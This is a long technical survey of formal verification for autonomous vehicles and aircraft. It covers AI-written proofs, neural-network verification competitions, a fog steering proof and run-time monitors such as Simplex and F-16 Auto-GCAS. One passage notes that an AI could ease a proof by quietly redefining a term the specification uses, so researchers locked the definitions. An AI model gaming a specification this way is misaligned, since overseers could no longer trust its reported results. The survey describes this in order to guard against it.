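| Method | What engineers supply | What they get | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model and a requirement | A proof, or the steps to a violation | Timing and logic where several programs interact |
| Theorem proving | A program or model, a requirement and invariants | A proof for any number of parts or any input | Critical code that seldom changes |
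| Reachable sets | Equations, ranges for the unknowns and a time limit | A region containing every possible state | One manoeuvre with uncertain measurements |
| Differential dynamic logic | A control rule, equations and invariants | A proof for unlimited time and all permitted values | A control rule that many vehicles or speeds will share |

Verifying one vehicle may require several tools. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso (2020) used one tool for a simulated Mars rover's decisions, a second for the interface that supplies information for those decisions, and a third for the link to its actions. Such combinations appear in 31 of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed. Only 18 used theorem proving, probably because it has taken so much expert labour.

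### How AI has changed the cost

The standard example of the labour that formal verification requires is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of program, or about 435 lines of program per person per year. *OevIT Vorstudien Los 1 Software* (January 2026), a study for the German government agency Cyberagentur, concluded that formal verification of software, given the effort required, had never reached broad industrial use.

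Language models suit this work because a small, trusted program checks every proof, so an invalid one only means another attempt, as Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that, working with a partner called Theorem, it had used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. No one will read the almost 1.5 million lines this averages per library, so confidence in the proofs depends on the checker and the specification.

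Claude took its specifications from existing tests that feed random inputs to a library, and proved that the tested code would not crash on any input. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, describes one bug in an image decoder that random testing had missed for years. It appeared only with about 64 MB of input and over 2 GB of memory. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them.

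The comparison with seL4 is inexact because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a library that never crashes may still return wrong answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a model of the processor and operating system. They also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, so they do not address faults like the one with the train doors.

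*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, November 2026) addresses the harder task of proving that programs give the right answers. The researchers had Claude write 37 published algorithms in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and prove them correct. The algorithms included Dijkstra's shortest-path method, which route planners use. Nineteen passed within a day of the researchers recording them, but thirteen took a month or more, partly because work stalled until the team had developed new techniques. For one of the hard algorithms that passed within a day, a person only chose the problem and watched progress.

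These are elapsed days rather than hours of work, and Wesselink and colleagues did not compare them with unaided experts. The algorithms were also well known enough that they could have been in Claude's training data, unlike a manufacturer's private braking code. Even so, a small engineering group can now do a task that used to require a specialist team, provided it can write the specification.

### Proving the right property

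A prover cannot detect that a requirement is missing from a specification. For example, software can satisfy "the doors are never open while the train moves" even if it never opens the doors, opens them on the wrong side, or opens them while stopped in a tunnel. A full specification must also require that the doors open when the train has stopped at a platform, on the platform side only.

AI is better at reasoning about a given property than at working out which property matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal correctness proofs. It found eight from the source code alone and all 21 when researchers also supplied the rule that the code should obey. The gap may narrow, since with a different method, code review, the same model found 11 of the bugs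 from the source alone and a newer model found 15. But source code cannot reveal a requirement that nobody thought of, and many requirements for trains and cars come from operators, accident reports and law.

Wesselink and colleagues had a person approve each algorithm and its specification before the proof began, and then locked both. They also locked every definition the specification used, because an AI could otherwise make a proof easier by redefining a word such as "path" without changing the specification's text. They banned unproved assumptions and tested each specification on random inputs before the proof. An engineer can also easily check a specification by planting a deliberate fault in the software, because the specification is too weak if the proof still succeeds.

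### How proved systems fail

The model may differ from the vehicle, as in the earlier stopping-distance example, where the real brakes took half a second to engage. Ishii's results indicate roughly how common such differences are, even in simulation. The remedy they suggest is to turn the proof's assumptions into conditions that a computer can check during operation.

Sensors and processors also fail. The door program might use a wheel sensor to detect when the train has stopped, but on a slippery rail a braked wheel can lock while the train keeps sliding. The program then opens the doors of a moving train, even though it is behaving as proved. Engineers can include some faults in the proof. *LAPSE* (2026) does this for processors that skip an instruction, so that the proof covers runs with and without the fault. However, a proof can cover only the kinds of fault that someone has listed.

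Other failures start where proved code interacts with unproved code. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested a proved compression program with random inputs and found a memory fault in the unproved software beneath it. Mismatches can also arise between documents, as with the misprinted following-distance formula. FlashProve, a cryptographic tool, has a paper, a proved protocol and running code, but its developers do not promise that all three match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

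Finally, software changes after the proof. Suppose an update to the train's passenger displays slows the shared computer, so that the controller decides every 0.2 seconds instead of every 0.1. The braking code is unchanged, but a train that accelerates with 53.1 metres left now passes the signal by 3 metres. Rerunning the proof would reveal the problem only if someone had measured the new interval and put it into the model.

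Rerunning proofs can itself take work. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that was unchanged and still correct after seven years but did not pass a newer version of the prover. Ochem, who works for a company that makes such tools, estimated that repairs would take several days and gave the job to an AI agent. If AI makes such repairs routine, manufacturers will have less excuse for shipping an update with an outdated proof.

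## Proving what a neural network will do

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function and repeats this over many layers. Training sets the weights, and a single weight usually means nothing by itself, so an engineer cannot find a braking rule or an invariant by inspecting them. But the arithmetic is known, so a program can calculate how far the output can move when the inputs vary within a given range. The main way to do this is bound propagation.

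### Carrying a range through two neurons

Suppose a tiny network steers a car back to the middle of its lane. Its input *x* is the car's distance to the right of the centre, from 0 to 1 metre, and its output is the steering to the left in degrees. It has two neurons, each with a ReLU, a unit that passes positive values and turns negative ones to zero:

- *p* = ReLU(4*x*)
- *q* = ReLU(4*x* − 2)
- steering = *p* − *q*

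At 0.25 metres, the network steers 1 degree. At 1 metre, *p* is 4 and *q* is 2, so the network steers 2 degrees. The second neuron caps the steering, and the true range is 0 to 2 degrees.

An engineer wants to prove that the steering never exceeds 3 degrees and never turns the wrong way. The simplest form of bound propagation carries a range through each step:

1. Since *x* lies between 0 and 1, 4*x* lies between 0 and 4. The ReLU changes nothing, so *p* is between 0 and 4.
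2. 4*x* − 2 lies between −2 and 2. The ReLU removes the negative part, so *q* is between 0 and 2.
3. The steering is therefore at most 4 − 0 = 4 degrees and at least 0 − 2 = −2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove either requirement. Steering of 4 degrees would need *p* = 4 and *q* = 0 at the same distance, but *p* is 4 only at 1 metre and *q* is 0 only up to half a metre. The calculation allows this combination because it treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on *x*. The wet-road calculation in the previous section made the same mistake when it gave two cars different braking on the same road.

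Splitting the input helps because the values of *x* used to bound *p* and *q* can't differ as much within a narrow piece. The table shows the combined result when the engineer cuts the metre into equal pieces and bounds each one separately.

| Pieces | Bounds on the steering |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2° to 4° |
| 2 | 0° to 4° |
| 4 | 0° to 3° |
| 8 | 0° to 2.5° |

Four pieces are enough to prove both requirements, for every position between 0 and 1 metre.

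A better method, CROWN, bounds each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers, so the bounds can depend on *x*. A ReLU never returns less than its input, so *q* is at least 4*x* − 2, and the steering is at most 4*x* − (4*x* − 2) = 2. Over this range *q* is also at most 2*x*, so the steering is at least 2*x* and never negative. Here, one pass gives the exact answer. In a network with thousands of neurons, the small gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, and tools still have to split.

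Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but a small colour image has thousands of inputs, and halving them all would give too many pieces to check. Tools for images split neurons instead. They treat positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases, since the ReLU is a straight line in each. Every neuron whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so the tools discard a case as soon as its bounds show it is safe. They also search for counterexamples, because a bound that fails to prove safety may just be too loose.

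### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its developers compressed the advice tables into 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network has five inputs, which describe the relative position and motion of the two aircraft, and five outputs, which score the possible advice ("clear of conflict" or one of four turns). One requirement is that a network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

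In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues checked such requirements with a tool called Reluplex. It extended a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to handle ReLUs, and split a neuron into cases only when necessary. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

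Eleven teams entered 13 tools that year. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, and each problem had a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, and the best tool on each set received a score of 100 for that set. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost, which matters because several organisers also enter tools.

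| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Problems settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,991 | 0 |

The winner combines CROWN with splitting on a graphics processor. It also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it beat verifiers that specialist groups had developed for years.

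The next table shows what share of the problems α,β-CROWN settled in each year. The problems were not identical, so small changes mean little.

| Networks | Parameters | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Power-grid predictions | 4,000 to 680,000 | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 95.6% | 80.0% |
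| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 100% | 100% |

Size is only one of the obstacles. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but in some of its problems only a single pixel can change. Transformers also use operations that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. The vision transformers accounted for 77 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to settle, and CIFAR-100 for another 40.

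The traffic-sign result is less reassuring than its percentage suggests, because in all 36 problems that α,β-CROWN settled in 2026, it found a change to the pixels that made the network misread the sign. No tool proved a traffic-sign property in either year.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the 2026 problems was trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 of full brightness in every pixel of a small photograph. It classified 57 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it robust on only 35 per cent.

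A proof from these tools also deserves less trust than one from a theorem prover, because no small, separate program checks it. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, against 123 for the winner. The team that set these problems had removed any for which it could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. In 2025 NNV returned 190 proofs for the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, and 19 of them counted as wrong once Kaulen and colleagues allowed for differences in how computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that others can check.

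### A proof about steering in fog

Most image problems in the competition let each pixel change slightly and independently, but fog changes the whole picture a great deal, in a particular pattern. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) presents a way to verify steering under such changes and compares the proofs with driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator.

Researchers trained four small networks to turn a camera image into a steering command, two for a highway and two for an urban road with tighter corners. For each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. They controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 mph.

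The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, which left 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on each side of a centred car. To turn that distance into a steering limit, Ghalan and colleagues worked out how far a constant steering error of *e* radians carries a car with speed *v* and wheelbase *L*:

1. The error turns the car at *ve*/*L* radians per second.
2. After *t* seconds, the car points *vet*/*L* radians away from the lane's direction.
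3. It therefore drifts sideways at *v*²*et*/*L* metres per second.
4. Over *T* seconds the drift adds up to *v*²*T*²*e*/(2*L*) metres.

The car travels at 8.94 m/s and has a wheelbase of 3.005 metres. With *T* = 1.85 seconds, a drift of 0.668 metres corresponds to a steering error of 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

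For the fog, Ghalan and colleagues rendered a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same spot and blended them according to a single number. At 0 the image is clear, at 1 it is fully foggy, and at 0.41 every pixel has moved 41 per cent of the way from its clear value to its foggy one. They did the same for night and low sun. The verifier then has only one unknown number to handle instead of thousands of pixels, so splitting the input works again. They split the range from 0 to 1 into 16 pieces at each spot. With only four pieces, one of the bounds was 1.07 times the tolerance.

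They averaged the steering changes along the road because a brief error that soon reverses does little harm, while a steady one carries the car out of its lane. An earlier version that used the worst single image had rejected networks that drove well. The dial could take a different setting at each of the urban road's 133 spots, so ten settings per spot would make 10¹³³ combinations. But the worst average is the average of each spot's worst case, so the verifier could treat each spot separately and finish in minutes.

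| Training and condition | Highway: driving | Highway: proof | Urban: driving | Urban: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only, fog | Stayed in lane | Yes | Left lane | No |
| Clear only, night | Left lane | No | Left lane | No |
| Clear only, low sun | Left lane | No | Left lane | No |
| All four, fog | Stayed in lane | Yes | Stayed in lane | No |
| All four, night | Stayed in lane | Yes | Stayed in lane | No |
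| All four, low sun | Stayed in lane | Yes | Stayed in lane | Yes |

The table omits the clear-weather cases, where the steering change is zero by definition. The proof results matched the driving results in ten of the twelve cases. No network with a proof left its lane, though the urban network came close in low sun, using up the entire 2.19 feet.

Some failures appeared only at intermediate settings. For the urban network trained only in clear conditions, the average steering change in fog was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 times at a setting of 0.41. In low sun it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a setting of 0.60. The network would have passed a check at full strength alone in both cases, although the car left its lane on every lap.

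Ghalan and colleagues say this explains those failures, which seems doubtful. The cars drove only at full strength, where the calculated change was within the tolerance, so a peak at 0.41 cannot have put them out of their lane. An average over a whole road can hide a large error on one bend, which may be what happened. The verifier's verdict was correct, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Someone still needs to test the cars at the intermediate settings.

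It is clearer why the two urban cases that drove cleanly, fog and night, got no proof. No single setting of the dial takes that network past the tolerance, but if the setting can change at every spot, about every 14 metres, some patterns reach 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 at night. The researchers found actual patterns that do this, so the proof did not fail because of loose bounds. Real fog does come in patches, but it is very unlikely that every patch would push the steering the same way. The proof therefore had to cover harsher conditions than the network would probably meet on the road. Even so, the network's lane-keeping in fog may have been fragile. When the researchers trained sixteen more versions and drove them against a stricter standard, none passed, and every version that reached the fog test failed it.

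### How far the steering result reaches

The 1.85 seconds in the tolerance is a fitted constant for how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose it from the highway laps and reused it on the urban road. They report that the highway verdicts would still hold at 1.5 seconds, roughly a driver's reaction time to a surprise. The urban findings are more sensitive to this value. By the formula above, 1.5 seconds raises the tolerance by about half, which would put the fog peak and both of the patterns just described within it. Only the low-sun peak would remain outside, at 1.23 times the tolerance.

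A blended image may also differ from anything a camera would record. Blending a daytime picture equally with a night picture with headlights produces a double exposure, not a picture of dusk. All the driving took place in a simulator, with networks far smaller than those in many road vehicles. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that perception networks can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic ones.

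Faster tools will make it possible to verify larger networks, but engineers will still need a specification to verify them against. To prove that a car brakes for pedestrians, an engineer would have to define every image that contains a pedestrian, and no formula describes "a pedestrian" in pixels. The usual substitute requires only that the network give the same answer for a labelled image and all images close to it. Widening this range of pixel values enough to include night scenes does not solve the problem, because the range would then also include images that no camera could take.

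Physical formulas do not easily solve the problem either. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard equation for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but they had to abandon it because the network reacted far more strongly to the equation's fog than to the simulator's. They left out rain because the simulator draws it with random elements that interpolating between two images cannot represent.

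### Proving the loop of network and vehicle

One way to address the specification problem is to specify the network's estimate instead of the image. Mitra and colleagues point out that engineers can't realistically define lane markings by pixel colour, but can require a lane detector to report the car's distance from the centre with a small error. Mitra and colleagues call such a requirement a perception contract. Suppose the estimate is never more than 0.2 metres wrong, and engineers prove that the steering keeps the estimated distance below 0.4 metres. The car then stays within 0.6 metres of the centre, inside the 0.668 metres available in the CARLA study.

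This divides the work sensibly. The second half is an ordinary proof about control software and motion, which can be done with differential dynamic logic or reachable sets. The first half still rests on data, because the contract compares the estimate with the true position, which no network verifier can determine from the weights. Researchers have used contracts to find the range of light levels and sun angles in which an automated landing system is safe. They start with a wide range and shrink it until both the data and the proof support it. The result is a set of operating conditions, which is what a regulator needs, though its reliability depends on the images used to find it.

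Other researchers include a model of the camera in the proof. They train a second network to generate plausible images from the vehicle's position, then join it to the controller. For an aircraft taxiing along a centre line, the combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the scene. Nine tools solved all 60 competition problems built on this taxiing network. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so engineers also have to measure how well those images cover what a real camera would see. Another approach models the scene as triangles and calculates exactly what the camera would see. It took about an hour for a road scene with up to 800 triangle edges, although a later version is much faster.

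Proofs of the whole loop matter because steering changes the car's position and therefore the next image, so small errors can build up. Such proofs are already possible when there are few inputs. In 80 competition problems, a single network with six inputs and 275 parameters combined a small drone's controller with an approximation of the drone's motion, and tools had to prove or disprove that the drone settles into stable flight. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, proving 68 and refuting 12, while the next-best tool solved nine. Researchers have also proved the safety of simulated racing cars that steer by laser scanner, but Mitra and colleagues note that this method has not scaled to the networks that process camera images.

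Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found throughout that the methods do not scale to large models and that few researchers have validated them in the real world. Retraining a network, like any other software update, also leaves its proof outdated. Rerunning the calculation for a small steering network takes minutes, but researchers have yet to establish how to carry a proof of the whole loop over to a retrained network.

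A monitor on a moving car has to rely on something the car can measure. It can't simply check the perception contract, because detecting an error in the car's estimated position would require its true position.

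## Adding a monitor that takes over from unproved software

A drone flown by a neural network can measure its distance from the aircraft ahead, even if nobody can prove what the network will do. If the distance gets too short, a small program that has been proved correct can take control and brake. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It is the most common form of run-time assurance, which means guarding against unsafe behavior by unproved software while it runs.

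A Simplex design has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which does the job well but which nobody has verified;
- a trusted fallback, which does less but which engineers can prove safe;
- a monitor, which checks at intervals whether the untrusted controller may continue;
- a switch, which connects one of the two controllers to the vehicle.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the Simplex design to the problem of trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, date the name "Simplex" to 1998 and quote a later summary, "using simplicity to control complexity". The fallback controller only has to keep the vehicle safe, so it can be simple enough to verify with proof methods that fail on neural networks.

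### The three conditions in NASA's rule

A trusted fallback is useless if it takes over too late. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a general rule for avoiding this, using differential dynamic logic inside a theorem prover. The team, at NASA's Langley Research Center, treated the untrusted controller as a black box. Their rule uses a safety requirement, a monitor condition that lets the untrusted controller continue, and a handover condition from which the fallback can cope. Engineers must prove three things:

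1. At the start, the system is safe and meets either the monitor condition or the handover condition.
2. Whatever the untrusted controller does between two checks, the system stays safe, and if it no longer meets the monitor condition, it meets the handover condition.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Suppose one drone follows another and must stay at least 10 metres behind. Both fly at between 5 and 15 m/s, so the gap can close at up to 10 m/s. The fallback brakes at 2 m/s² until the follower slows to 5 m/s, a speed at which it can't gain on the leader.

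Call the required spacing *D*, the greatest closing speed *dV*, the time between checks *t* and the braking rate *A*. Just after a check, the gap can shrink by *dV* × *t* before the monitor looks again. Braking then takes *dV*/*A* seconds, during which the closing speed falls steadily to zero, so the gap shrinks by another *dV*²/(2*A*). The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback unless the gap exceeds

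*D* + *dV* × *t* + *dV*²/(2*A*)

With a check every half second, this is 10 + 5 + 25 = 40 metres. With a check every two seconds, it is 10 + 20 + 25 = 55 metres.

The half-second version meets all three conditions. The follower starts more than 40 metres behind. If the gap is more than 40 metres at one check, it is at least 35 metres at the next, whatever the network does in between. From 35 metres, braking reduces the gap by at most 25 metres, which leaves at least the required 10.

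The inequality printed in the paper is wrong, because the gap it requires shrinks as the delay grows. For checks two seconds apart it requires 31 metres, a gap at which the follower could hit the leader. Anyone using the rule should rederive the gap or take it from the prover's file.

Slagel and colleagues also proved a version that returns control to the untrusted controller. It adds the requirement that the monitor condition hold again before the fallback gives up control. In the example, the fallback might keep control until the gap reaches 50 metres. If the leader also slows to 5 m/s, the gap never reopens, and the follower stays safe but remains under the fallback's control.

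### What ASTM F3269-21 asks of the design

Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM International's F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems...* (2021). It was written with drones in mind and covers any "complex function" that has not been through the usual aviation development process, such as a neural network or a component bought from a car supplier.

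The standard adds an input manager to the fallback, monitor and switch. It rejects impossible data, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and checks whether measurements agree. Designers must develop all four components to the level of rigour that a safety assessment sets. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that this is the level the guarded function would otherwise have needed. Designers save effort by applying it to a small monitor and a simple fallback instead of a large network.

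Designers must also account for every delay from the sensor's measurement to the end of the recovery. In the drone example, a sensor delay of 0.3 seconds and a switching delay of 0.2 seconds would add 5 metres to the 40. The design must also prevent harmful jolts when control switches, ensure that the vehicle always takes commands from exactly one source, and detect and handle failures in the guard's own parts.

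Designers also have to work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and a fallback can deal with it. The aircraft may use the untrusted function only in those conditions. For example, if the follower's range sensor reaches 50 metres, a monitor that needs a 55-metre gap at full closing speed has no coverage at that speed. With no other delays, checking at least every 1.5 seconds would bring the required gap within the sensor's range.

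ASTM F3269-21 is less strict about false alarms. It recommends that the designer set an acceptable rate and prevent rapid switching between controllers. It also advises against using a monitor to excuse a badly designed controller. A buyer can therefore infer from a claim of compliance that the monitoring system has the right parts, but still has to ask for its coverage, delays and false-alarm rate.

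With a monitor in place, a company can improve the guarded software after certification with less new approval work. This advantage should last only while the proof's assumptions hold. For example, if a new network lets the follower fly at 20 m/s, the closing speed rises to 15 m/s and the half-second gap to almost 74 metres.

### When the machine guards the pilot

The untrusted controller can also be a person. The standard's example is automatic ground-collision avoidance, in which a computer takes over from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground caused 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

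The system on the F-16 compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. A student pilot in Arizona once blacked out during a fast manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and the pilot regained consciousness and pulled up harder.

Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, reports that testing up to 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system,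 and said it had saved at least that many pilots and aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is also about to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

This is unusually good evidence for a run-time guard because it includes real emergencies. But someone must judge, for each save, that the pilot would not have recovered alone, and the count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes of this kind, but that figure describes its capability rather than its record in service.

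The designers of Auto-GCAS had to decide whether the pilot could override the computer. At first the test team let the pilot override the recovery at any time. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* quotes a tester, Mark Skoog, as saying they changed their minds because even a slight input in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum altitude, and some recoveries lost hundreds of extra feet. An aircraft descending at 200 m/s loses 60 metres, or about 200 feet, in 0.3 seconds. The F-16's pilot can nevertheless end the recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This lets the pilot stop a faulty recovery, but it also lets a disoriented pilot stop a correct one.

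### Blending instead of switching

A last-moment takeover suits an emergency but would be a poor way to fly near a limit for long. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes switching as disruptive for this reason and proposes transferring control gradually. The method uses a control barrier function, a number computed from the vehicle's state that stays at zero or above while the vehicle is safe.

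For the drone, a suitable number is the spare distance that would remain if it started braking now. Call it *h*:

*h* = gap − 10 − (closing speed)²/4

The usual kind of filter uses *h* to limit the controller's commands. The smaller *h* is, the more slowly the filter lets it fall, and at zero the filter doesn't let it fall at all. At each moment the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested.

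Singletary and colleagues use a simpler calculation that mixes the requested command with the fallback's. The fallback's share is e^(−β*h*), where β is a constant the designer chooses. The share is close to zero when the vehicle has plenty of room and exactly one at the limit.

The table compares the methods when the follower is closing at 10 m/s and its network commands it to keep that speed. The filter lets *h* fall by at most half its value per second, and β is 0.2 per metre.

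| Gap | Spare distance *h* | Braking by switching | Braking by closest safe command | Braking by blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 20 m | None | None | 0.04 m/s² |
| 50 m | 15 m | None | 0.5 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 5 m | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |
| 35 m | 0 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

Switching leaves the network in control until 40 metres and then brakes fully. The other two methods intervene earlier and more gently. However, their proofs assume continuous control, so a real computer needs an extra margin for the time between its calculations. NASA's switching rule already includes this margin.

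Neither approach is always better. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that filters can make commands jump back and forth, while a Simplex system can let the untrusted controller operate only within the limits covered by the fallback's proof. They widen those limits by preparing several fallbacks and choosing among them as conditions change.

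### The F-16 tests

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to test blending on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. They flew 14 scenarios in five flights. A human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and had instructions to break the limits.

The aircraft had to keep its load between 0.2 and 4 g, stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and not cross a geofence, which is a boundary on the map. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The computer simulated this turn from the aircraft's current state to find how close the aircraft would come to any limit, and took more control as the margin shrank. In one test the pilot flew towards the geofence. After the computer turned the aircraft parallel to it, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards it, but the aircraft stayed inside. In the longest test the pilot repeatedly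 tried to exceed several limits over ten minutes.

The researchers report success in all 14 scenarios. The aircraft respected every altitude limit and geofence, but its measured load exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. The computer had capped the commanded load, but the aircraft overshot the command in a way the simplified model did not include. A tighter cap or a better model should fix this.

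Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control moved between the fallback and the pilot, who was pushing against the limits. Giving the pilot less control there would have reduced the motion, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some. The system also began intervening rather far above the floor, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The model treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind.

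The tests show that the method can work on a full-sized jet against someone trying to defeat it, but they give little idea of how often it would fail. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The corresponding figure for the 1,670 ground-collision recoveries is about 0.2 per cent. No AI flew the aircraft in these tests, although supervising AI is one of the method's intended uses. Singletary runs a company, 3Laws, that sells this kind of technology.

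### How guards fail

A monitor that uses the same faulty sensor as the controller will be wrong at the same time. Suppose the follower's range sensor reads 20 metres too long. The monitor switches at an indicated 40 metres, when the true gap is 20 metres. Braking needs 25 metres, so the follower hits the leader at about 4.5 m/s. The log looks normal until the impact, because every recorded gap was acceptable or triggered the right response. Only a separate measurement would reveal the error, because a constant error doesn't affect a comparison of the change in the gap with the two drones' speeds.

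Copying the sensor or the software does not help if all the copies share the fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, since learned components tend to fail together. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry is software faults shared by identical copies and the established defence is to use diverse designs.

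A shared power supply or computer can have the same effect. An F-16 that crashed in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in less than 30 seconds its inertial navigation and ground-collision systems had both started to fail. The pilot lost flight instruments and the system meant to protect a disoriented pilot together. Another F-16, which crashed off Taiwan in January 2026, did not yet have the ground-collision system. A former instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system could not have acted if the mission computer supplying its data had failed.

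The guard can detect some bad data. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the first requirement for automatic ground-collision avoidance is to do no harm, so the system switches itself off if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude. This stops it from pulling the aircraft towards the ground, but leaves the pilot unprotected, so the cockpit needs to show when the system is off.

A monitor can also intervene needlessly. If an operator wants the drones 50 metres apart, a monitor with a 55-metre threshold will constantly interrupt normal flight, and someone will be tempted to disable it. Engineers can detect this by replaying each intervention and checking whether the untrusted controller would have broken the limit. Lowering the threshold alone would reduce protection, but more frequent checks or stronger brakes allow a lower threshold without that loss. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance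 System* (2025) evaluates a NASA version for light aircraft and measures both protection and nuisance.

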